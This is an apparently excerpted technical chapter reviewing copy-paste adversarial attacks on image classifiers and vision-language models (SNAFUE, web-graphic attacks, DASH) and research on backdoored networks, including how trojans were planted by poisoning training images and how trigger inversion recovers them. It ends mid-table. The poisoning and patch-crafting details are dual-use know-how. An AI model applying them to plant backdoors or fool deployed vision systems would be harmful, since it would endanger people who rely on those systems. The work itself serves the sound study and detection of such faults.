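To make the earlier attacks by hand, a person had to notice the coloured circles in the patches and then think of a traffic light. In a 2022 paper, Casper and colleagues automated both steps with a program called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). An embedding is the list of activations that an image produces in one layer of a network. SNAFUE compares the embeddings of synthetic patches with those of about a quarter of a million natural images, and a person looks only at the images it returns. They studied a ResNet-18 classifier trained on ImageNet.

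### How SNAFUE works

1. For a chosen source and target class, the program makes 30 synthetic patches and keeps the ten that work best.
2. It runs the ten patches and all the natural images through the classifier and records their activations in the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores.
3. It weights the synthetic embeddings to emphasise what the ten patches have in common.
4. It calculates how similar each natural image is to each synthetic patch.
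5. It takes the 300 natural images that are most similar to any of the ten patches. It leaves out every image for which the classifier ranks the target class among the ten most likely.
6. It pastes each of the 300 at random places into the 50 validation photographs of the source class, and keeps the ten images that raise the classifier's confidence in the target class most.

Without the exclusion in step 5, a search for ways to turn bees into flies would mostly return photographs of flies.

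The synthetic patches again come from BigGAN. Casper and colleagues kept the loss term that penalises resemblance to the target class but dropped the terms that favour realistic patches, since natural images would replace the patches anyway. The natural images come from ImageNet's validation set, the smaller TinyImageNet, and two collections of labelled surfaces, textures and objects. Casper and colleagues give the total as 265,457, but the counts they list for each collection add up to 245,457.

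Trying every natural image on all 50 photographs would take about 13 million classifications for each pair of classes. SNAFUE uses 15,000 for its last step and about 61,000 to make the synthetic patches, though the latter take more computation each because they also require gradients. It computes the embeddings of the natural images once and reuses them for every pair.

### Comparing embeddings

The penultimate layer suits this comparison because the class scores are weighted sums of its activations. In a ResNet, this layer also averages each activation over all positions in the picture. If a patch covers a share $a$ of a picture, a class's score is therefore roughly $(1-a)$ times its score for the original picture plus $a$ times its score for the patch alone. Suppose the source class leads the target class by $m$ in the original picture, and the target leads the source by $d$ in the patch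 alone. The target overtakes the source if

$$d>\frac{1-a}{a}\,m$$

SNAFUE's patches cover about 15% of the picture, more than twice the share of the earlier square patches, so $d$ has to be at least five to six times $m$. If "bee" leads "fly" by 2, the patch alone has to favour "fly" over "bee" by more than 11. This is approximate, because earlier layers mix information across the patch's edges. A patch can also behave differently alone and in a scene, as the pufferfish patch that looked like a crane shows.

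SNAFUE measures how similar a natural embedding $u$ is to a synthetic embedding $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they have no active feature in common. It ignores the overall strength of the activations, so an image with activations of 4 and 2 gets the same cosine as one with 2 and 1. But the strength affects $d$, so two images with the same cosine can have very different effects. This is one reason to test the 300 candidates on real photographs.

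Each synthetic patch has accidental details, and the weights are meant to reduce their influence. For each feature $j$, the program computes the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of its activation over the ten patches. Their ratio is the coefficient of variation, which determines the weight:

$$w_j=\begin{cases}1-\mathrm{cv}_j & \text{if } \mathrm{cv}_j\le 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{with}\quad \mathrm{cv}_j=\frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j+\epsilon}$$

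Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a coefficient of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75. All ten patches probably activate it, so it may well be what makes them work. A feature with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6 has a coefficient of 1.5 and a weight of 0, because only a few of the patches activate it strongly. An artifact of BigGAN that appears in all ten patches would also get a high weight.

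Casper and colleagues also multiply each synthetic patch's embedding by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the patch works. If three patches raise the confidence in the target by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their weights are 1, 0.4 and 0. But multiplying an embedding by a positive number does not change its cosine with another embedding, so if the program works as they describe, the weighting only removes the weakest of the ten patches.

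### Results on similar classes

Casper and colleagues define a patch's success rate as the share of photographs that the classifier assigns to the target class with the patch, minus the share it assigns there without the patch. If the classifier labels 2 of 50 bee photographs "fly" without the patch and 27 with it, the success rate is 50%.

They first ran SNAFUE on all nine successful copy-paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew of, three each from Carter and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues, and their own earlier work. SNAFUE found working natural patches for all nine. These patches usually showed features similar to those that people had found, along with some new ones. Because all nine pairs of classes were already known to be vulnerable, this tests whether SNAFUE can find an existing weakness, but it doesn't show how often SNAFUE returns a misleading result.

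A broader search used each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as a source and the five classes the classifier most confused with it as targets. It also covered 100 pairs of unrelated classes, with ten kinds of clothing as sources and ten traffic-related targets, such as "street sign" and "fire engine". The table gives the share of patches with a success rate of at least 50%.

| Patches | Successful on at least half |
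|---|---|
| Natural patches, similar classes | 3,451 of 50,000 (6.9%) |
| Best natural patch for each similar pair | 963 of 5,000 (19.3%) |
| Pieces of target-class photographs, similar classes | 10.4% |
| Natural patches, clothing → traffic | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |

Casper and colleagues report 19.5% for the best patches, which does not match their count. They also report that for all but one of the 5,000 similar pairs, at least one natural patch fooled the classifier on at least one photograph. This is a very low bar, because testing ten patches on 50 photographs gives 500 attempts per pair. If each attempt had only a 1% chance of success, 99% of pairs would still have at least one success.

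### Luck in the screening

Any search that tries many candidates and keeps the best will find some that work by accident. Suppose that 1% of completely unrelated natural images happen to turn at least half of the bee photographs into flies, perhaps because they cover the bee's stripes. If the program screens 300 of them, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 95\%$$

On average, it would find three. A researcher who saw only those three would probably think of something that they had in common.

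SNAFUE found far fewer successes than that, an average of 0.69 per pair of similar classes. Unrelated images would give the same average if about one in 435 of them worked by accident. Casper and colleagues did not report results for 300 randomly chosen natural images screened in the same way, so we can't tell from the published results whether the true accidental rate is higher or lower.

All 3,451 successes occurred in 963 of the 5,000 pairs, an average of 3.6 each. If every image had the same one-in-435 chance, about half of the pairs would have had at least one success, but only 19% did. Something about certain pairs therefore made success more likely. Several of the natural patches may share a feature, which is what SNAFUE is designed to find. But the classifier may also distinguish some pairs so poorly that many kinds of disturbance change its answer.

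Casper and colleagues did run a control with patches cut from the middle of target-class photographs and screened in the same proportion. These succeeded 10.4% of the time on average, more often than SNAFUE's patches, so SNAFUE's natural patches are not unusually powerful. The result also shows that a low success rate is normal for natural patches of this size. A photograph of a traffic light that fails on most images of bees may still contain something that the classifier treats as evidence for "fly", just as a photograph of a fly does.

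Pieces cut from photographs of the target class work much better when the attacker can choose a different piece and position for each picture. *Copy and Paste* (2019) describes an attack that cuts the most salient part out of each of several photographs of the target class, such as a lion, and pastes these parts into a picture of something else, such as a water bottle, at random sizes and positions. For every picture tested, at least one of 50 candidates produced a wrong answer. SNAFUE's task is harder because the same patch has to work on many photographs and at random positions.

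The control does not measure how often a patch succeeds by luck, because it uses pieces of the target rather than unrelated images. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the attack on a robot-controlling model, included a more suitable control. Its optimised patches made the robot freeze 82.0% of the time on average when the attacker had access to the model's gradients, and 67.3% without them, while unoptimised patches still froze it 25.0% of the time. If Casper and colleagues had found a similar effect from unoptimised patches on ImageNet, much of their 6.9% could have come from the mere presence of a patch.

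They also seem to have used the same 50 photographs to choose the ten best patches and to measure their success. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so the choice was limited, but reusing them makes the patches look better than they are, because the selection favours patches that happened to do well on those photographs. For example, a patch that would work on 40% of all bee photographs has about a 10% chance of working on at least half of a particular set of 50. Measuring the difference would require new photographs.

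In a separate test on 100 random pairs of classes, Casper and colleagues varied the size of the search. Screening more natural images gave better final patches, as expected when there are more candidates to choose from. Using anywhere from 4 to 64 synthetic patches gave about the same results. They think the synthetic patches for a given pair are largely redundant. SNAFUE can therefore run faster with fewer synthetic patches, which take up most of its running time, but the search may keep finding the same weakness and miss others.

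### Clothing and traffic

Casper and colleagues chose clothing and traffic because clothes usually appear with people, and a car could kill a pedestrian it misidentifies. They knew of no earlier copy-paste attack that worked on a whole source class with an unrelated target.

The synthetic patches usually worked on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. About 54% of the natural patches worked on at least one of the 50 photographs, and 87 of the 100 pairs had such a patch. This is expected from the formula above, because the target's score starts far behind when the classes are unrelated, and SNAFUE excludes the images that most obviously favour the target.

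Casper and colleagues leave open whether the weakness lies in SNAFUE or in copy-paste attacks generally. Testing every natural image on a few of these pairs could have helped settle this. If that had turned up much better patches, the problem would be the embeddings. Otherwise, the synthetic patches probably rely on something natural images rarely contain, and so would be little help in predicting which ordinary objects will confuse the classifier.

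### Where the search goes wrong

Casper and colleagues list five ways in which SNAFUE can fail. The simplest is that the collection of natural images may lack the feature that matters. If it contained no traffic lights or other coloured lights, SNAFUE could not find the bee attack. SNAFUE can also miss a feature that is in the collection, for instance because other things in the images containing it change their embeddings.

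Sometimes the natural patches resemble the target class. In one case, SNAFUE made the classifier mistake hippopotamuses for Indian elephants by pasting in images of African elephants. The filter lets such images through if the target class is not among the classifier's ten most likely answers, so a person has to notice that the result is trivial. A stricter filter would remove more of these images, but it would also remove images that reveal a real shortcut. For example, a classifier that strongly associates traffic lights with flies might well rank "fly" among its top ten answers for a traffic light.

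In other cases, the ten patches have nothing obvious in common, as when SNAFUE looked for ways to make the model mistake damselflies for dragonflies. Patches can also have too much in common to be helpful. Among those that made the model mistake redbones for vizslas, both reddish-brown dog breeds, several showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and nobody could tell by looking which of these mattered. A researcher could test this by pasting in brown animals on other backgrounds, or grass without animals, but SNAFUE does not.

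The last two problems concern putting the result into words, a step that SNAFUE leaves to people. Casper and colleagues tested whether a program could do this too. For each of five sets of ten patches, the image-captioning model BLIP described every patch, and the 2022 version of ChatGPT summarised the ten captions.

| Attack | What the patches show | Summary by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope → carton | Cats | Cats |
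| Tandem bicycle → tricycle | Young children | Children and babies |
| Target "killer whale" | Black and white birds | Birds |
| Target "fiddler crab" | Red or orange cars | Vehicles, mainly cars |
| Target "spatula" | Parallel lines | No clear common theme |

The summaries for cats and children were right. Those for birds and cars named the object but left out the colours that probably connect them to killer whales and crabs. The program did worst on the three associations that Casper and colleagues attribute to the network's internal representations. People would find these harder to guess than biases in the data. Descriptions of individual images are the wrong starting point for finding them, because someone describing a photograph of a red car will usually mention the car first. Today's models describe pictures much better than BLIP did, but they would still need to be told to look for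 colours and patterns.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) found that SNAFUE was among the best of nine tools at helping people recognise deliberately planted faults, though none of the tools led people to the right answer more than half the time.

### Searching web graphics

Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025), in *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, automated the search without synthetic patches. They attacked CLIP and related models, whose training pictures come from the web, where logos and advertisements are common. They used CLIP to select about 87,000 logos, symbols and pieces of text from a collection of web pictures, and removed any text that exactly matched a class name so the search could not just rediscover the "iPod" note.

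For each target class, they pasted each graphic, sized to a tenth of the picture, at random places into ten pictures from each of the other classes. They kept the graphics that most often produced the target and then looked for the best position, which was usually the top middle of the picture. The best graphics worked on up to 90% of pictures, and combinations of text and graphics came close to 100% in some cases. Text was the most effective, followed by graphics that contained text and then graphics without text. Many graphics also worked on models other than the one used to find them.

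Some of the results are easy to understand. Misspelled words such as "senors" pushed the answer towards "senior", and red and white designs like the Japanese flag pushed it towards "Japan". Brown logos made models more likely to say that a person had brown hair.

This experiment is better than SNAFUE's in two ways. Qraitem and colleagues measured success on pictures they had not used in the search, so a graphic could not score well just because it suited the search pictures. They also covered the area where the graphic would go and discarded every picture that the model then got wrong, so a graphic got no credit for hiding something important. Both precautions are essential when there are 87,000 candidates.

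The 90% is not comparable with SNAFUE's 6.9%, however. Several of the tasks behind the 90% had only two to four possible answers, such as judging whether a person is smiling or which of four age groups they belong to, and it is much easier to change an answer when there are so few. SNAFUE's patches had to produce one particular class out of 1,000. CLIP is also especially sensitive to text in images, as the typographic attacks had already shown.

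### Searching with language and diffusion models

Newer searches use a language model or a diffusion model to suggest what might mislead a network. Gandelsman and colleagues used both to build attacks from CLIP's neurons. They note that an attack can fail because the language model leaves out the true class or the diffusion model leaves out the misleading object. In their examples, maps of the image areas that influenced CLIP showed that the misleading objects contributed most to the wrong answer.

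*AngleRoCL* (2025) describes an even simpler attack on object detectors. The attacker asks an image generator for an object such as a stop sign with its usual shape, colour, text or pattern removed. The resulting pictures mislead several detectors, and the attacker needs no access to their weights. *From What to How* (2025) uses a program to flag components inside CLIP that respond unusually strongly to pictures of the wrong class, and people then inspect those components. This process found more than 220 failures, including some that involve ambiguous names (the bird and the machine called "crane"), compound names such as "Egyptian cat", printed text and misleading objects.

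The closest successor to SNAFUE is a program by Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*. It looks for photographs that make a vision-language model answer "yes" when asked whether it can see an object that is not there. Like SNAFUE, it first creates synthetic images and then finds natural ones with similar embeddings. A diffusion model generates a picture, and the program adjusts the numbers that guide the diffusion model to minimise

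$$-\log p_{\text{VLM}}(\text{"Yes"})-\log\big(1-p_{\text{det}}(\text{object})\big)$$

The first part falls as the vision-language model becomes more confident that the object is present. The second part falls as a separate object detector becomes more confident that the object is absent, so it has the same purpose as the term that stops a feature-level patch from resembling its target.

For each object, the program makes 50 such pictures and retrieves the 20 photographs most similar to each from a collection of about five billion. It keeps only the photographs that fool the model and in which the detector doesn't find the object. It then retrieves 50 photographs similar to each of these and checks whether they also fool the model. Augustin and colleagues compared this with a version in which a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might be misleading. The table gives the number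 of misleading photographs for 380 objects, with the number of groups of similar photographs in brackets.

| Model | From written descriptions | From optimised pictures |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 99,300 (1,892) | 221,700 (3,895) |
| LLaVA-NeXT Vicuna | 162,400 (3,632) | 252,000 (4,632) |
| LLaVA-NeXT Mistral | 78,500 (2,001) | 133,800 (3,229) |

Optimising pictures against the model being tested therefore found 1.6 to 2.2 times as many misleading photographs, and stranger ones. The language model suggested waterfalls and other water for "dam", while the optimised pictures also led to cartoon frogs, bare feet and a park bench. PaliGemma reported a leopard in photographs of beads, perhaps because some beads have a leopard pattern.

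When people checked 3,800 of the photographs found for PaliGemma, 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were unclear, so most of the mistakes are real. The totals are a poor guide to how often the models go wrong in normal use, because the program searched billions of photographs for the ones that fool them. Other models made the same mistakes at very different rates. On average, the photographs fooled one model that used CLIP to process images 60% of the time, but two sizes of Qwen2-VL only 18% to 19% of the time and Llama 3.2 only 11%. The wording of the question also mattered. PaliGemma answered "yes" to 72% of its photographs on average over 11 wordings, but to only 31% when the question resembled one it had been trained on.

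These are whole photographs with nothing pasted in, so they avoid the hard edges and odd combinations of a copy-paste attack. But the cause of the mistake is harder to identify, because a photograph of beads also has a background, lighting and a style, and neighbouring photographs that cause the same mistake share many of these.

### How much of a gap is luck

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) ran the kind of control that SNAFUE lacked. For each object, GPT-4 suggested up to 32 items that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. A detector ranked photographs of the object by how clearly each item was visible. The researchers compared how often a model recognised the object in the 50 or 100 highest-ranked photographs and in the same number of lowest-ranked ones, and kept the item with the largest gap. GPT-4o-mini, for example, recognised objects in 88.0% of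 everyday photographs from the COCO collection when the chosen item was present and 67.6% when it was not.

Because they kept the largest of many gaps, some of that gap had to be due to chance. To measure how much, they ranked the photographs at random 16 times, kept the largest gap, and repeated this to get an average. The table shows the original gap and this average in percentage points.

| Model | COCO | Random, COCO | ImageNet | Random, ImageNet |
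|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.2 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2 | 14.8 | 8.6 | 17.7 | 9.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 16.0 | 8.4 | 15.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.4 | 10.6 | 11.9 | 8.3 |

Random rankings produced gaps half to three quarters as large as those the real search found. The real gaps were larger in every case, which is good evidence that the models rely on surroundings to some extent, but the 20.4-point gap for GPT-4o-mini, taken alone, overstates the effect by about a factor of two. The random baseline may be slightly too low if more than 16 suggestions per object survived the researchers' filters. Hosseini and colleagues later added Qwen3.5, a model from 2026, and found gaps of 10.5 points on COCO and 13.8 on ImageNet, but gave no random baseline for it.

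## Do these methods find a fault that was planted on purpose?

Nobody knows for certain why a traffic light makes a classifier mistake a bee for a fly, so nobody can check whether an explanation of it is right. Casper and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2023 benchmark by planting the faults themselves. They trained a classifier to give a particular wrong answer whenever a picture had a particular feature, ran nine tools on it, and asked people to identify the feature from the images the tools produced. Researchers call this kind of fault a trojan, or backdoor, and they call the feature that sets it off the trigger. Normal testing misses the trojan because ordinary test pictures do not contain the trigger.

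### Twelve trojans in one network

Casper and colleagues took a ResNet50 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained it for two more passes through the training set, after altering or relabelling a small share of the pictures. They chose the target classes at random, along with a source class for each trojan that needed one. The finished network was 2.9 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures. The table shows how often each trigger produced its target class on validation pictures.

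| Trigger | Kind | Source → target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any → bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any → albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallet → orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolf → goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any → vizsla | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any → ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy bank → ruler | 96.0% |
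| Wood grain | Style | Ladle → capuchin | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural feature | Any → cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural feature | Any → bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural feature | Any → cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural feature | Any → spoonbill | 42.8% |

The patch triggers are small images that cover about 8% of the photograph. The researchers pasted them into one training picture in 3,000, at random places and with random changes of colour. They also blurred the edges, because the network might otherwise have learned to respond to any sharp border. For the style triggers, they again altered one picture in 3,000, using a program that redraws a photograph with the colours and textures of another image, such as jaguar fur.

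The natural-feature triggers needed no image editing. For example, a separate detector found training photographs that already contained a fork, and the researchers relabeled those photographs "cicada". Casper and colleagues consider these trojans perhaps the most realistic, because an ordinary network learns to connect forks with food in much the same way. They are also the weakest. A fork is often a small item in a crowded scene, and the detector probably missed some forks, so those pictures kept their original labels.

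Half of the patch and style triggers work on only one source class. For every picture of a wallet with a green star that the researchers relabelled "orangutan", they added the star to a picture of something else and kept its original label. The network therefore had to learn that "a wallet plus a green star gives an orangutan", which has the same form as "a bee plus a traffic light gives a fly".

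Many tools for explaining a network mark the parts of a picture that most affected its answer. Casper and colleagues tried 16 of them on pictures that contained a patch trigger and measured how well the marked area matched the patch. Most struggled to beat a program that marks edges. The only consistent exception was occlusion, which covers one part of the picture at a time and records how the answer changes. Someone looking for an unknown fault would not have pictures of the trigger, so the main study used tools that do not need them.

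### Nine tools and a thousand people

Seven of the nine tools already existed. They were the feature-level patches, the pixel patches of Brown and colleagues, four versions of feature visualisation, and TABOR, a program for reconstructing small trojan triggers. The two new ones were SNAFUE, the automated search for natural images, and a variant of the feature-level method that fine-tunes the generator.

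The original feature-level method gets one patch from each search. The variant adjusts the generator's weights $\theta$ until patches made from random inputs $z$ fool the classifier on average. Leaving out the terms that make patches readable, it looks for

$$\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z,x,t,l}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(C(x'),\,y_{\text{targ}}\big)\Big]\quad\text{with}\quad x'=A\big(x,G_\theta(z),t,l\big)$$

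After one such search, a researcher can generate as many patches as needed and keep the best. The patches also looked different from the original method's.

The researchers used each tool to make 100 images for each trojan and kept the ten with the lowest loss. They ran ten surveys, one for each of the nine tools and one that combined the images from all of them. Each survey had 100 participants, and nobody took more than one survey. For each trojan, participants saw the images and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The wrong options were similar to the trigger in colour or meaning.

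People did best with the feature-level patches, the fine-tuned generator, SNAFUE and one version of feature visualisation. The best tool led them to the right answer 49% of the time. If people either recognised the trigger or guessed at random among the eight options, the share they recognised was

$$\frac{0.49-0.125}{1-0.125}\approx 42\%$$

Images made to raise the target class's score were more useful than images made to activate the ten inner neurons that most strongly supported that class. Casper and colleagues think the network usually recognises a trigger through many neurons together, so viewing a few neurons separately gives a partial and distracting picture. This counts against looking for odd neurons one at a time. Combining the images from all nine tools gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin.

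The ranking of the leading tools is uncertain. With 100 people per survey, the standard error for one tool on one trojan is up to 5 percentage points, so two tools need to differ by about 14 points on that trojan for the difference to be unlikely to come from chance. There are also only 12 trojans, and different tools did well on different ones.

No tool reliably helped people find the style triggers. This may be partly because a square patch can't change the style of a whole image, but feature visualisations, which fill the whole image, failed too. TABOR's results also show a weakness of multiple-choice questions. Its images were essentially noise, but Casper and colleagues suspect that on some style trojans the noise happened to resemble the correct option more than the others, which made the tool seem better than it was.

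They also tested whether CLIP could replace the participants by matching the images to the eight options. People were more accurate and more consistent. CLIP dates from 2021, and a current vision-language model might do better.

In a more direct test of SNAFUE, Casper and colleagues added the four patch triggers to its collection of natural images and ran the search again. The true trigger was among the final ten images for only two of the four trojans. All four triggers worked at least 92% of the time, so the final screening would almost certainly have kept them. SNAFUE must have lost the other two earlier, either because their embeddings did not resemble those of the synthetic patches or because of the filter that removes images too close to the target class. The filter is a plausible cause, since a network trained to label a red wolf with a strawberry on it as "goose" may also give "goose"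 some confidence for the strawberry alone.

### A competition to beat 49%

From September 2023 to March 2024, the organisers offered $4,000 to whoever could best help people find the 12 triggers. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entries had to beat the 49% record in the same kind of survey. Yun and colleagues won and set a new record with another fine-tuned generator. Moore and colleagues, who used a diffusion model to redraw a pixel patch, came second.

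Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, give the second-placed team's results for each trigger. The average recognition rate is 45%, so only the winners can have beaten the old record. People recognised the clownfish 92% of the time, the sandwich 88%, the fork 85%, the smiley emoji 82% and the donut 76%. They recognised the green star 45% of the time and the strawberry only 17%, although both triggers worked more than 90% of the time, so a strong link between a trigger and a wrong answer does not guarantee a readable image.

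The four style triggers averaged 12.5%, the same as guessing. But two of them scored 5% and the apple scored 3%, so some of the images steered people towards a wrong option. The jaguar style's target was the vizsla, a breed of dog, and the team's program described the patch as a dog standing in grass. The search had drifted towards the target class despite a loss term meant to prevent this.

These descriptions also show how well the method works without a list of options. The program named four of the 12 triggers correctly (clownfish, green star, fork and donuts) and came close on two, describing the smiley as "a yellow object with a face in it" and the sandwich as a hamburger. It got the green star right, but fewer than half of the participants did, perhaps because the other options included similar shapes.

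### Four secret triggers

The organisers had also planted four natural-feature trojans that the original paper did not describe, and offered $1,000 for each. Each team could make one guess per trojan, using any method. The table shows the guesses listed in the competition report by Casper and colleagues. The column headings give the target class, with the true trigger in brackets.

| Team | Lawn mower (spoon) | Drum (carrot) | Coho salmon (chair) | Punching bag (potted plant) |
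|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen (SNAFUE) | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", so 15 of the 20 guesses were right. This is much better than the survey's result, even though the teams had no list of options. But the teams were experts with six months to work on the problem, and they could rule out patches and styles because they knew that all four triggers were natural objects. The chair trojan worked only 17.6% of the time, the lowest rate of all 16 trojans, but four of the five teams still found it.

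Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, does not produce images. It uses CLIP to turn a word into a direction $v$ in the classifier's activation space, then calculates how strongly the score $s_c$ of class $c$ rises along that direction. The word's sensitivity is

$$S_c(v)=v\cdot\nabla_h s_c$$

where $h$ is the list of activations. A language model supplied the words. Many of them score high for innocent reasons, as "stick" might for "drum", so Nicolson calculated the same number for an ordinary ImageNet network and ranked the words by the difference. Yun and colleagues also made use of an ordinary network. A network that has learned to label pictures of carrots "drum" may start to confuse classes that look like carrots with drums. They therefore looked for classes that only the trojaned network confused with the target and checked whether their patches resembled those classes.

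### Recovering triggers in thousands of networks

Reese and colleagues' paper is the final report of TrojAI, a programme on planted faults, or trojans, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its evaluators gave research teams networks with and without trojans and scored how well the teams' programs could tell them apart. One of the two main approaches was trigger inversion, which uses the network's gradients to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, a typical program looks for the smallest patch that makes the network output that class. If a class has a planted trigger, a very small patch is usually enough, so a class with an unusually small patch is suspicious. Such a program does not need to know the target class in advance.

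In the four image-classification rounds from June 2020 to February 2021, the team from Purdue University scored an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92 with trigger inversion. AUC is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen trojaned network higher than a randomly chosen clean one, and guessing would give 0.5. Another team scored 0.61 to 0.71 in three of the same rounds, so the results depend heavily on the details of the search. A high AUC shows that a program can detect a faulty network, but is only weak evidence that it has found the right trigger.

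One experiment in the TrojAI report checked this with networks that classified traffic signs. The evaluators optimised small patches on the signs to cause a consistent mistake, without specifying which one. They then examined the patches that worked more than 80% of the time on trojaned networks. When the attacked sign had a planted trigger, 73% of these patches caused the same mistake as the trigger, and most of those also looked like it. This is good evidence that an optimised patch can reveal the real cause of a mistake when that cause is strong. On average, the patches worked about as well on clean networks, but only trojaned networks showed a long tail of very high success rates for small patches on the signs.

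Trigger inversion can also find styles. UNICORN, a TrojAI method that searches for patches, filters and other changes to a picture, reconstructed triggers that worked 95.6% of the time on average across eight kinds of attack on small and ImageNet-sized pictures. *InverTune* (2025) reports that a similar method for CLIP can handle triggers spread over the whole picture. For the benchmark's style triggers, producing an image that people can interpret may therefore be harder than finding one that works.

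### A working trigger that is not the planted one

A reconstructed trigger can work without being the one that somebody planted. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) explains this using the network's internal activations. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the activations that a picture $x$ produces at some layer. Training with a trigger creates a region $R_t$ of activations that leads to the target class, and the planted trigger moves most pictures into it. An alternative trigger is any other change $\pi'$ for which

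$$\varphi(\pi'(x))\in R_t$$

for most pictures. Many different changes may satisfy this. *What Response Marginals Miss* (2026) accordingly treats finding any trigger that works and finding the exact planted one as separate problems.

The distinction matters for copy-paste attacks because a description is usually tested by checking that a natural image causes the mistake. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, ran nearly the same procedure on networks where they knew the cause. They trained 50 face recognition networks, each to identify anyone wearing a particular accessory, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, as one chosen person. For each network, they first optimised a synthetic pattern that made the network output this identity. They then compared the pattern with photographs of 50 accessories, found the position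 and size at which each accessory fitted it best, and pasted the accessories onto faces to see which worked. The photographed accessories were similar to the planted ones but not the same items.

For 92% of the networks, the best accessory fooled the network more than 80% of the time, but an accessory of the right type and colour was among the top five for only 74%. So in at least 18% of the networks, a natural object worked very well while the true trigger was missing from the top five. When the researchers added 101 unrelated objects to the collection, this share rose to at least 28%. Some of these objects may be near misses, such as sunglasses of the wrong colour, but a natural image that works does not prove that the description behind it is exactly right.

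The synthetic pattern was still a useful guide. Searching with it found the right type and colour of accessory for 74% of the networks, compared with 56% for pasting every accessory at many places and sizes. In the larger collection, the figures were 68% and 38%. The gap was widest when two accessories had to appear together. Combinations found with the pattern fooled the networks 89% of the time on average, compared with 49% for combinations found without it. However, the exact pair was among the top five in only two of ten networks.

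In a test for whether a network had a trojan at all, the method flagged five of the ten clean networks. Raj and colleagues took this as a sign that those networks had unintended triggers, which can arise without poisoning. But the method searches every identity and 50 accessories, so it also has many chances to find something that works by luck.

Successfully repairing the network doesn't reliably show that the reconstructed trigger is accurate either. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that reconstructed triggers often looked little like the originals, even when the target class was right, but researchers could still use them to retrain a network to ignore the trojan. If they knew the target class, even retraining with randomly generated images in place of a trigger brought the trojan's success rate below 30%.

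### From planted faults to natural shortcuts

Casper and colleagues warn that trojans may be much easier to find than ordinary faults, because planting one tends to create an unusually strong association. The numbers for the fork trojan support this. They relabelled about 800 of ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures, or about one in 1,500, as "cicada". An average class has about 1,200 pictures of its own, so about two in five pictures labelled "cicada" showed a fork. Few natural coincidences in ImageNet can be as consistent and as unrelated to the class. The trojan changed the model's answer in 31% of cases, whereas small photographs of the target class itself had almost no effect in the earlier patch experiments.

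The benchmark was easier than a real investigation in other ways too. The researchers gave every tool the right target class, and the source class where there was one, whereas someone investigating an ImageNet classifier would have 999,000 ordered pairs of classes to consider. They also chose triggers that the general public would easily recognise. Real shortcuts can be textures, lighting or backgrounds, which are closer to the style triggers that nobody could identify.

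The tools missed about half of the planted faults under these conditions, so their failure to find a shortcut in an ordinary network is very weak evidence that there is none. A success on the benchmark shows only that a tool can turn a strong association into an image that people can match to the right object.

Some of the wrong guesses about the secret triggers may still describe real associations in the network. SNAFUE led to the guesses "boxing gloves" as the trigger for "punching bag" and "barrel" as the trigger for "drum". Boxing gloves and punching bags often appear together, and barrels look like drums, so an ordinary ImageNet classifier could easily treat one as evidence for the other. The organisers had to mark both guesses as wrong because they had not planted those associations.

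This is also why the two methods that found all four secret triggers are hard to apply to natural shortcuts. Both compared the trojaned network with an ordinary one. A shortcut learned from ImageNet's photographs is likely to exist in the ordinary network too, so the comparison filters it out along with the legitimate features.

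## Is the mistake due to the classifier's shortcut or to artefacts of the method?

In the trojan benchmark, researchers could check every explanation because they had planted the faults themselves. With an ordinary classifier, they see only that an image with something pasted into it gets the wrong label, which could have at least four causes.

The patch with coloured circles could make the classifier label bees "fly" for several reasons. The classifier may have learned to treat coloured circles as evidence for "fly", which is what the researcher hopes to establish. But the patch could also work through a detail that nobody has identified, such as a hidden motif that the search built into it, or a fingerprint, a regularity that a generator leaves in its images whatever they show. The pasting could be responsible, since it adds hard edges, covers part of the bee and puts an object into the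 scene at an odd scale. Or the patch might look like a fly, in which case the label is hardly a mistake.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Learned association with the named feature | Paste in a natural image of the feature | It causes the mistake much more often than unrelated images do |
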